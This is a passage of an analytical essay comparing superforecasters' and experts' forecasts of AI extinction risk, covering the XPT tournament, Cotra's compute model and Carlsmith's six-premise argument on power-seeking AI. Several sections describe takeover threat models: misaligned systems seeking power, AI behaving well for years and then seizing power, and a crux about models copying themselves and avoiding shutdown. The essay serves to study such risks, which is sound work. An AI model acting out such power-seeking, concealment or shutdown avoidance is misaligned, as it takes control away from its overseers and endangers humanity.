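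Both groups' medians pass a basic consistency check. The superforecasters gave AI extinction a 0.225% chance and AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. Their forecast for extinction given AGI therefore can't be higher than 1.7%, because 13% of anything higher would exceed 0.225%. Their forecast was 1%. The same calculation gives the experts a limit of 10%, and their forecast was 6%. These answers provide no evidence that thinking about AGI as a separate stage changed either group's overall forecast.

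Extending the deadline to 2200 makes a larger difference. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' figure triples, while the experts' rises by only a sixth. Superforecasters seem to expect most of the danger more than 30 years after AGI arrives, while experts seem to expect it sooner. So part of the tournament's gap may come from its 2100 cut-off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also found fairly close forecasts over a thousand years, though for a broader set of bad outcomes.

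The survey has a serious weakness, however. Respondents had to assume AGI and give the probability of "human extinction", but unlike the tournament's question, the survey's didn't define extinction or require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from *all* causes by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the survey's figures given AGI. If respondents took the question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their answers, and the ratio of 6 would describe their views about extinction from any cause.

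Most respondents probably had AI in mind, because they had just spent months on a tournament that treated AI as a separate risk. But some may have included other causes, and this alone would bring the ratio closer to 6.

Rounding could also matter. A commenter on Hadshar's post found it strange that the superforecasters' figure went from three significant digits (0.225%) to one (1%). If the median superforecaster had meant 0.5% and rounded up, the true ratio given AGI would be 12, and the assumption of AGI would have widened the gap. The usual problem with comparing medians also applies.

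### Answers that contradict each other

The hypothesis can be true only if some participants were incoherent or left something out, and many were incoherent. The median superforecaster in the survey gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, but only a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because such growth is the definition of TAI and the later date allows 30 more years for it. Experts from all fields contradicted themselves more, giving 16% and 10%.

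Medians can't create this kind of error, because if everyone in a group gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median must do the same. The name "transformative AI" probably made the growth seem more likely by suggesting a cause for it, as mentioning loss of control did in the AI Impacts survey. The experts' answers were also unstable. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the experts who took the survey had given a median of 16.9% on the growth question during the tournament.

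Both groups also gave inconsistent answers about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, but 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain gaps this large, although people may agree with a statement on a hunch that they wouldn't express as a probability.

Experts and superforecasters both answered both forms of the question. The difference between the groups was 10 percentage points when people gave probabilities and 23 when they agreed or disagreed. These are differences in shares of people, not in probabilities of extinction, and neither form divides a scenario into stages. But they show that changing the form of a question can affect experts more than superforecasters.

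Individual forecasts could be much worse. One participant complained about people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and about someone who forecast that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. It isn't clear how many such answers remained in the final results.

### The superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a model of when transformative AI might become possible. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this, so she used several biological comparisons, or *anchors*, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation performed over all of evolution. This produced a wide range of possible requirements, with a probability for each.

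Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation. This depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much developers are willing to spend and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Combining these forecasts with the range of requirements gives the probability that enough computation will be available by a given year.

The XPT included questions about all three trends, so the institute could replace Cotra's figures with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected slower change in hardware and spending, with the price of computing halving every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and spending on the largest training run doubling every 8.4 years, compared with her 2.5. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question was about image classification, where progress is easier than on transformative AI in general.

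With the superforecasters' inputs, Hadshar found that the model gave a probability of TAI of about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own, less cautious inputs gave 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 35% for 2070 is still about nine times the 3.75% the superforecasters gave when asked directly about TAI.

Compounding is one reason the model's figure is so high. If the superforecasters' rates for hardware and spending continued from 2025 to 2070, the largest training run in 2070 would use about 80,000 times as much computation as the largest in 2025, before counting improvements in algorithms. Prices that halve every four years may sound slow to fall, and someone who forecasts TAI directly may never calculate the effect over 45 years.

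But the superforecasters supplied only some of the model's inputs. The range of computation requirements, which strongly affects the results, comes entirely from Cotra. The tournament had no question about it, and Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably reject it along with other assumptions in the model. Several teams argued in their rationales that AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs as well as more computation, which would mean the model leaves out a stage.

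Such a forecaster could hold both numbers without contradicting herself. If she gave a 35% chance that enough computation will be available by 2070, and an 11% chance that everything else needed for TAI will then be in place, her forecast for TAI would be about 3.75%. The other requirements would include any missing scientific ideas and an economy that grows by more than 15% in a year. If the survey's definition of AGI is closer to what the model describes, the relevant direct forecast is 13%, and she would need to give the remaining steps a 37% chance.

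The re-run shows that a staged model can raise a forecast substantially when people adopt its assumptions as well as its stages. Nobody walked the superforecasters through the model, so the re-run doesn't show whether they would have raised their own forecasts. Only about 32 of them had answered the questions that supplied the model's inputs, although using only the answers from those who later took the survey made no difference to the result.

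Some of the superforecasters' inputs already look too low. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, before the tournament had ended. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who found that even Cotra had underestimated the growth in effective computation, which accounts for better algorithms.

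More accurate inputs would therefore raise the model's probability and move it further from 3.75%. That doesn't settle which forecast was better. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating the computation required, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If so, better forecasts of prices and spending can't make the result reliable.

### Both groups in the same model

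Hadshar repeated the exercise with Epoch's Direct Approach model, which estimates the computation needed from how AI performance has improved with scale, without biological comparisons. This time the post gives results for both groups, with experts from all the tournament's fields because too few AI experts had answered the relevant questions.

| Probability of TAI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
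|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% | 4.3 | 12 |
| Direct Approach model | 53% | 65% | 1.2 | 12 |

This is the closest the tournament's records come to a matched structure, and whether the gap shrank depends on how one measures it. The ratio almost disappeared, while the difference in percentage points stayed the same. High probabilities can't have large ratios, so odds give a fairer comparison. The experts' odds of TAI were 4.9 times the superforecasters' in the direct answers and 1.6 times in the model. By that measure the gap did shrink. (A passage of caveats in Hadshar's post gives the model's results as 35% and 46%, but the rest of the post has figures close to 53% and 65%, and the ratio is small either way.)

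Much of this agreement is automatic, because the groups supplied only current spending, its growth and the rate of algorithmic progress, and the model used the same values for everything else. Two people who disagree completely about whether AI will transform the economy would get similar results from the model if they roughly agreed on the cost of training.

The result helps locate the disagreement. The experts expected spending to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year, and the superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%. These and the other differences in inputs have only a modest effect in the model, so most of the fourfold gap in the direct answers probably comes from something else, such as disagreement about whether enough computation would produce TAI. Neither model covers misalignment or extinction, so they can't be used to measure the gap at those stages.

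### What has been tested since

The 38 questions with known answers are also mainly evidence about the arrival of advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute examined three language model benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad as measures of AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and experts in the field had assigned 24.6%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, superforecasters had assigned 7.2% and experts 25%.

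The experts' views on AI progress therefore deserve more weight than the superforecasters'. That doesn't make them better forecasters in general, since they were less accurate than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups also did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Correcting the superforecasters' views on AI progress would close little of the gap on extinction if their other views stayed the same. According to their own survey answers, becoming certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their median forecast of extinction only from 0.225% to 1%. The same certainty would raise the experts' median from 2% to 6%, which would still be six times the superforecasters'.

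None of the resolved questions tested whether advanced AI would be misaligned, whether people would hand it power, or whether it could kill everyone. In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the institute asked a few forecasters whether they wanted to change their minds, and most didn't. This is easier to understand if their low forecasts depended mainly on the later stages.

The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. On the institute's June 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI, so they may now disagree little about the first stage. They could still disagree about extinction, because in 2022 the groups were already fairly close on AGI by 2070 but differed by a factor of six about what would follow.

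## Superforecasters and reviewers on Carlsmith's six premises

The tournament never asked both groups to give probabilities for one full set of stages. The closest thing to a test in which both groups use the same stages comes from a separate project. In 2022 and 2023, superforecasters worked through the argument in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and gave a probability for each of its six premises. A dozen other people also reviewed the report, and most of them gave probabilities for the same premises. However, these weren't the tournament's two groups, and nobody was randomly assigned a different set of stages.

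### The six stages

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, which he defines as systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They can also make plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. The table gives his 2021 figures and a brief reason why each stage might not happen.

| Stage | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Why it might not |
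|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the same work |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
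| High-impact failures | Systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Smaller accidents may already have made people act |
| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain the failures and fix the cause |
| Catastrophe | This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

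The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip a stage, such as one by a system deployed by accident. His total leaves out people misusing AI that does what they want.

Carlsmith also warns that his overall estimate is unstable. Using low and high guesses for every stage gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but did not publish new probabilities for the report's stages, so only the 2021 figures can be compared stage by stage. A gap measured from the revised total would be more than twice as large as one measured from the 2021 total.

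### How the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report. Twenty-one took part, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. They first worked alone, in September 2022.

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The final medians are based on the last forecast from everyone who had taken part by then. A change between the two rounds could come from persuasion, the new participants, or eight months of news that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

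Carlsmith collected the numbers on a page called *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with those of the twelve other reviewers, who included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. One of the twelve, Soares, used three stages instead of six. The table below gives the median answers of the other eleven, two of whom left a stage blank. Those medians, the products and the last column are calculated from the published answers.

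| Stage | Carlsmith | Eleven reviewers | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith divided by superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
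| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Stated total | 5% | 2% | 0.25% | 1% | 5 |

### Agreement up to a trillion dollars of damage

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the first three stages. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to build, compared with 21% using Carlsmith's figures.

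The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith about the fourth stage, which brought the running totals close together. The chance of misaligned AI causing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 comes to 10% on the superforecasters' medians and 14% on Carlsmith's figures. If AI has done that much damage, Carlsmith thinks there is a 40% chance that it goes on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters' median is 5%. By the logarithm method, this fifth stage accounts for about 65% of the gap between the two final products. The fourth and sixth stages account for another 57%, and the first three reduce the gap by 22%.

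The superforecasters thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did, so different views of how powerful AI will become can't explain the gap here. McCluskey attributed about half of the tournament's disagreement to such differences. The result fits better with the tournament's follow-up survey, in which most of the gap remained when people assumed AGI.

A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith agrees that damage on that scale is very far from humans losing control. He expects a scary failure to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to build less nuclear power. An AI seeking power would also need to get computers and money without anyone stopping it.

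But he sees ways the correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from the early failures. Safe systems might cost more or do less, so that cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. Some AI systems might also behave well for years after deployment and seize power only once they had become hard to resist. A forecaster could accept all of these points and still say 5% or 40%, depending on how well she thinks governments and companies respond to disasters.

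People who seem to disagree only about the probability of the fifth stage may also be dividing that stage differently in their heads. One forecaster might picture a single AI that has to escape, gather resources, defeat every attempt to stop it and then stay in control forever, and so multiply four modest probabilities. Another might picture thousands of misaligned systems in use around the world, any of which could start a takeover. Because Carlsmith's six stages don't break the fifth down further, this difference in structure would show up in the table as a difference in probability.

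### A stage that depends on values

The last premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Disagreement here differs from that at earlier stages because it depends partly on what people think makes a future good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave the premise 50%. He thought the values of AI systems that people had failed to correct would probably be only slightly off, and might even be better than human values.

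Carlsmith borrows his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord but tells readers they can use their own, so the superforecasters may not all have used the same one. In September 2022, nine of the 20 who gave a clear number for this stage said 95% or more, and seven said 20% or less. Six of those seven were among the ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. The median was 76.5%, but few people gave a number near it. A handful of people changing their minds, or a few newcomers with low estimates, could have been enough to lower the median to 40% by May 2023.

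The comparison is cleaner without this stage. Multiplying the probabilities of the first five stages gives a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 10.

### Multiplied and stated totals

Carlsmith's overall probability was five times the 1% that the superforecasters stated in May 2023, and 25 times the product of their medians for the six premises. The individual forecasts from September 2022 show how misleading a product of medians can be.

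Four of the 21 superforecasters gave forecasts whose totals can't be checked against the product of their stage probabilities. One skipped a stage, two gave totals that were too vague ("less than 1%" and "20% or around 0%"), and one made two sets of forecasts that the public spreadsheet averages together. Of the remaining 17, 13 gave a total that matches the product of their own six probabilities after rounding.

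One of the 13 forecasters stated a total of 0.000009%, and another 0.000002%. Nobody has an intuition that precise, so these two must have calculated their totals from their stage estimates, and most of the others probably did the same. The consistency between their totals and their stages is therefore not a sign of careful, coherent judgment, and the totals don't show how likely they would have said the catastrophe was if asked directly.

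The other four totals differ clearly from the products.

| Superforecaster | Product of own stages | Stated total | Answer on disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 20% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 20% |

Three of the four stated totals are higher than the product, as one would expect if multiplying many stages had given a result that was too low and the forecasters had noticed. The two largest differences may have a simpler cause. Both forecasters gave the same probability for their total and for disempowerment, so they may have answered the disempowerment question with its overall probability instead of its probability assuming the earlier stages.

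Expert 4's last answers, 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 6% for catastrophe, look very much like overall probabilities rather than conditional ones. If the 7% and 5% were overall probabilities, the chance of disempowerment given high-impact failures would be about 71%. The same reading of expert 9's answers gives about 38%. Replacing just these two answers would raise the superforecasters' median for disempowerment given high-impact failures from 13.5% to 20%. Carlsmith's summary of the other reviews also marks one anonymous computer scientist's figure for the last stage as a possible misinterpretation. A matched structure only works if people understand that each probability is conditional, and some of these careful, experienced forecasters may not have understood that.

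Multiplying the stage medians can also be misleading. In September 2022, it gave 0.9%, more than three times the median stated total of 0.25% (rounded to 0.3% in the spreadsheet). Multiplying each person's own stages and then taking the median gives about 0.2% for the 18 people who stated a usable total, so the higher figure comes mostly from multiplying medians.

By May 2023 the order had reversed. Multiplying the medians gave 0.2%, while the stated total was 1%. The spreadsheet has no individual forecasts for that round, so nobody can repeat the check from it. Multiplying the medians was off by a factor of about four in the first round, so it can't support a precise claim that the gap was 25 to 1 in the second. The 5 to 1 ratio is the safer figure for the overall forecasts.

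The two measures also changed in opposite directions between the rounds. The ratio between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' fell from 20 to 5 using stated totals, but rose from 6 to 25 using multiplied medians. Neither change is good evidence about whether discussing shared stages brought the superforecasters closer to Carlsmith or moved them further away, because other people joined between the rounds.

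### What people would have said without the stages

In a survey question about the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the six premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given the catastrophe directly, and if so in which direction.

This is the right question to ask, but the answers are hard to interpret. The question came in the survey's final section, after people had given their stage probabilities. It also opened with an explanation of how a chain of premises might bias people towards low numbers. Someone with no fixed opinion about the total might well conclude that hers was too low. Asking half the group for a direct forecast before they saw the stages would have avoided both problems.

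Two of the other reviewers made the comparison without being asked. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, got 0.4% from his six probabilities. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says this surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He suspected that having so many stages had lowered his estimate, even if the argument does need all of them.

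Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had the opposite outlook but reacted similarly. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%. He explains in the comments that his real view is more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

Comparing these two people comes close to a direct test of the hypothesis, because each has both a staged and an unstaged forecast. If Garfinkel's "couple of percent" means 2%, their unstaged forecasts differ by a factor of about 32 and their staged forecasts by a factor of more than 100. In percentage points, the gap is smaller with stages, at 43 rather than 63. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and Garfinkel was recalling what he would have said, but these figures don't support the idea that shared stages bring forecasts closer together in ratio terms.

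It is also unclear which of his two figures Garfinkel should believe. Carlsmith, replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, says that not splitting a claim into stages can hide how many conditions it depends on. On that view, Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent might have been too high, and the 0.4% might be a correction.

One reader of the reviews suggests that forecasters should be less afraid of giving a stage 100%, because caution at each stage lowers the overall probability of a long chain. The reader argues that leaving a stage out has the same effect as giving it 100%, and nobody objects to that. Three of the superforecasters gave 100% to at least one of the first three stages.

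There is little sign that multiplying stage probabilities is what keeps superforecasters' numbers low, because those who answered directly also gave low numbers. The tournament's superforecasters, answering directly, put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Good Judgment's superforecasters, working in stages, put existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.25%, and later at 1%. The comparison is rough, because the earlier date should lower the second forecast and the broader outcome should raise it.

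### The other reviewers

The eleven reviewers who used Carlsmith's stages gave totals from 0.00002% to 65%. The lowest came from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, and the highest from Kokotajlo. Multiplying their probabilities for each stage gives totals that differ by a factor of about two million.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo hardly disagreed about two of the six stages. Thorstad gave 75% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and Kokotajlo gave 77%, and both gave 98% to disempowerment being a catastrophe. But Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment being difficult, compared with Kokotajlo's 75%, and 0.5% to disempowerment, compared with Kokotajlo's 95%. The alignment and disempowerment stages account for about 82% of the gap between their overall estimates on a log scale.

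Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he has since argued that the leading mathematical results offered as evidence for this tendency face five challenges. Someone who rejects the premise that AI systems would tend to seek power should give a tiny probability to the stages that depend on it, however the scenario is divided.

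Two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team, both gave a total probability of 2%, but their estimates for the individual stages were almost opposite. A survey of only the final probability would have missed this disagreement.

| Stage | Wallace | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30% | 80% |
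| High-impact failures | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 75% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | No answer | 70% |
| Stated total | 2% | 2% |

Splitting a scenario into stages can show disagreements that are not visible in the overall probabilities. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but thought disaster was likely if they were built and were hard to make safe. The engineer expected the systems to be built and to be hard to make safe, but also expected early warnings to prevent serious damage. If somebody built an APS system next year, Wallace should become much more worried and the engineer hardly at all.

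All these people were reviewing a report that contained Carlsmith's own probabilities, which may have drawn their answers towards his. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah avoided this by choosing his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, but later thought his probability for high-impact failures was too low and would now say about 4%. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. His estimate was reassuringly close to Carlsmith's, though he is one person and was working from the same argument.

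### Two groups with the same stages

The reviewers and the superforecasters can serve as a rough substitute for the tournament's two groups. In September 2022, the superforecasters' median stated total was 0.25% and the eleven reviewers' was 2%, a gap ratio of 8. In the tournament, where both groups gave holistic forecasts of extinction by 2100, the ratio was 7.9.

The near-identical ratios are a coincidence, since the outcome, the date and the people all differ. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, a small group that ranged from Thorstad to Kokotajlo, so a few different invitations could have moved their median a lot. The reviewers' median was only twice the superforecasters' May 2023 median, but the reviewers had no second round of their own. Even so, nearly everyone in this comparison used the same six stages, and the first-round ratio was still not clearly below 8. It should have been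 if most of the usual gap came from people using different stages.

On the first three stages, the medians of the reviewers and the 2022 superforecasters were within eight percentage points of each other. The reviewers' medians were much higher for high-impact failures (65% against 30%) and disempowerment (50% against 13.5%). The comparison with Carlsmith showed disagreement at the same two stages, so the pattern is less likely to be a result of his own unusual views, although these are medians for small groups.

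Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two sides. Among the superforecasters, the ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median total of 0.15%, lower than the 0.35% of the eight others who stated a usable number. The experts' totals also varied more, from zero to 15%. With so few people, the difference in medians means little, but the totals show no sign of rising with expertise. The worried experts in other studies may differ from these experts in why they became interested in AI. Carlsmith similarly notes that he and most of the people he discusses these questions with are heavily selected for being concerned about them.

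### A shorter chain from the same superforecasters

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI in only two stages. Their median forecasts in May 2023 were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200.

Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, compared with the 1% they stated for the six-stage version. Having fewer stages could explain the gap, but the questions also differ in ways that would produce one anyway. The two-stage version allows 130 more years for the disaster. In the tournament's follow-up survey, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' probability of extinction. The two-stage version also covers any loss of control, including kinds that don't pass through Carlsmith's stages.

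The AGI forecasts show how much the choice of first stage can matter. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance and AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Both can be right because an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks, although Carlsmith has wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. A year earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and its AI experts 20%. Some of the difference between the tournament's forecasts and Good Judgment's may also come from definitions, since the published table of Good Judgment's forecasts doesn't define AGI. But if AGI meant the same thing in both sets of forecasts, the 2023 superforecasters thought it more likely by 2070 than the tournament's AI experts had, and still gave a low probability to the catastrophe.

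Carlsmith and the superforecasters still disagreed after the project. He moved somewhat in their direction and took their numbers as a reason to be more skeptical of his own reasoning. But their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so many years away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He saw the last stage as largely a question of ethics, where he had even less reason to defer to them.

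## Long debates over shared sub-questions

The Good Judgment superforecasters debated Carlsmith's report mainly with one another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought skeptics and worried experts together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

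### The participants and their forecasts

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the initial gap is weak evidence about experts and superforecasters in general.

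Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over billions of people wouldn't count, although it could in Carlsmith's argument.

Some XPT participants had blamed the tournament's stalemate on slow, anonymous comment threads. The collaboration had moderators, an online forum, and one-on-one video calls every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The last two columns below are calculated from the published forecasts.

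| Forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 250 | 24.9 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 53 | 27.9 |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 52 | 23.3 |

The medians moved a little closer together, but the ratio of the means hardly changed, because the skeptics' mean fell too. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4's release, which they could have seen without joining the project. The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the sixth gave no reason.

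The debate itself may therefore have changed very few minds. To measure its effect, the institute would have needed a similar group that made forecasts on the same dates without debating.

### Chains for extinction and for survival

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. At least five skeptics said that extinction would take many steps, and one of them added that failure at any step would make extinction very unlikely. A concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael, applied the same reasoning to survival and wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it depends on several conditions all being met.

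Soares had made the same point to Carlsmith. These lists are the most direct sign so far that the two groups divide the future differently, with skeptics multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction and concerned people multiplying those of the steps to safety. But the evidence is thin, because only one concerned participant is quoted making the argument, and the reasons people list after eight weeks of debate may not be the ones they used to reach their numbers.

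The two groups could mostly summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the gap. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned case left out the claim that survival needs many things to go right, though it included fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and bad incentives. If the groups did start from opposite chains, the debate doesn't seem to have led them to use the same one.

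### Cruxes and their value

The main task was to find *cruxes*, events whose outcome would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Participants and organisers suggested about 250. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions, each meant to take about ten minutes to forecast. It also collected longer forecasts on four questions, which took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030.

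For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then used the chain rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

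The *value of information* (VOI) measures how much a person should expect to learn from a crux. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, it is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far a new forecast *q* is from the old forecast *p*. With logarithms to base 10, the forecaster's crux has a value of 0.0045. A crux that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so this one gives her about 2% of the possible information. An event she considers almost impossible would score very little, even if it would shock her.

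The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they learn the answer to a question. Their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), where *a* and *b* are their forecasts. The VOD is their current disagreement minus the average disagreement they would have after each possible answer. A negative VOD means the answer would probably move their forecasts further apart.

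The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Yael and a skeptic called Blake.

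| | Blake | Yael | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 |
| Catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues average the two possible gaps using a weight of 22.2%, the geometric mean of the odds from Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. They report that the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a cut of 5.35%. That percentage is correct for the logarithmic measure, but they seem to have applied it to the gap in percentage points. The weighted average of the two gaps, 30.3 and 19.2 points, is about 21.7 points, a cut of 4.6%.

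Either way, the expected gap between Yael and Blake would shrink by only about one percentage point, and only because they disagree about how likely the crux is. Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, her current forecast, when weighted by her own 31.5% probability for the crux, and 21.9% when weighted by the compromise figure.

The same is true of any two people with coherent probabilities. A crux can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about whether it will happen. In an example from the collaboration, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks that transformation has a 1% chance of happening, while Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Almost all of their disagreement is therefore about one stage, and by 2030 they would nearly agree. The skeptics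 and the concerned group had no crux remotely like this.

Near-term events may together explain more of a disagreement than the roughly 5% that one crux explains. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask what participants would think if the events in several cruxes happened together, and doesn't know how strongly the cruxes are correlated. Twenty cruxes might explain most of the gap, or they might all measure the same thing and explain little more than one does.

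### Forecasts that assume the same event

The crux questions also show how far apart the groups would be if both assumed the same event had happened. The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if each event happens, and the last two columns are calculated from those medians.

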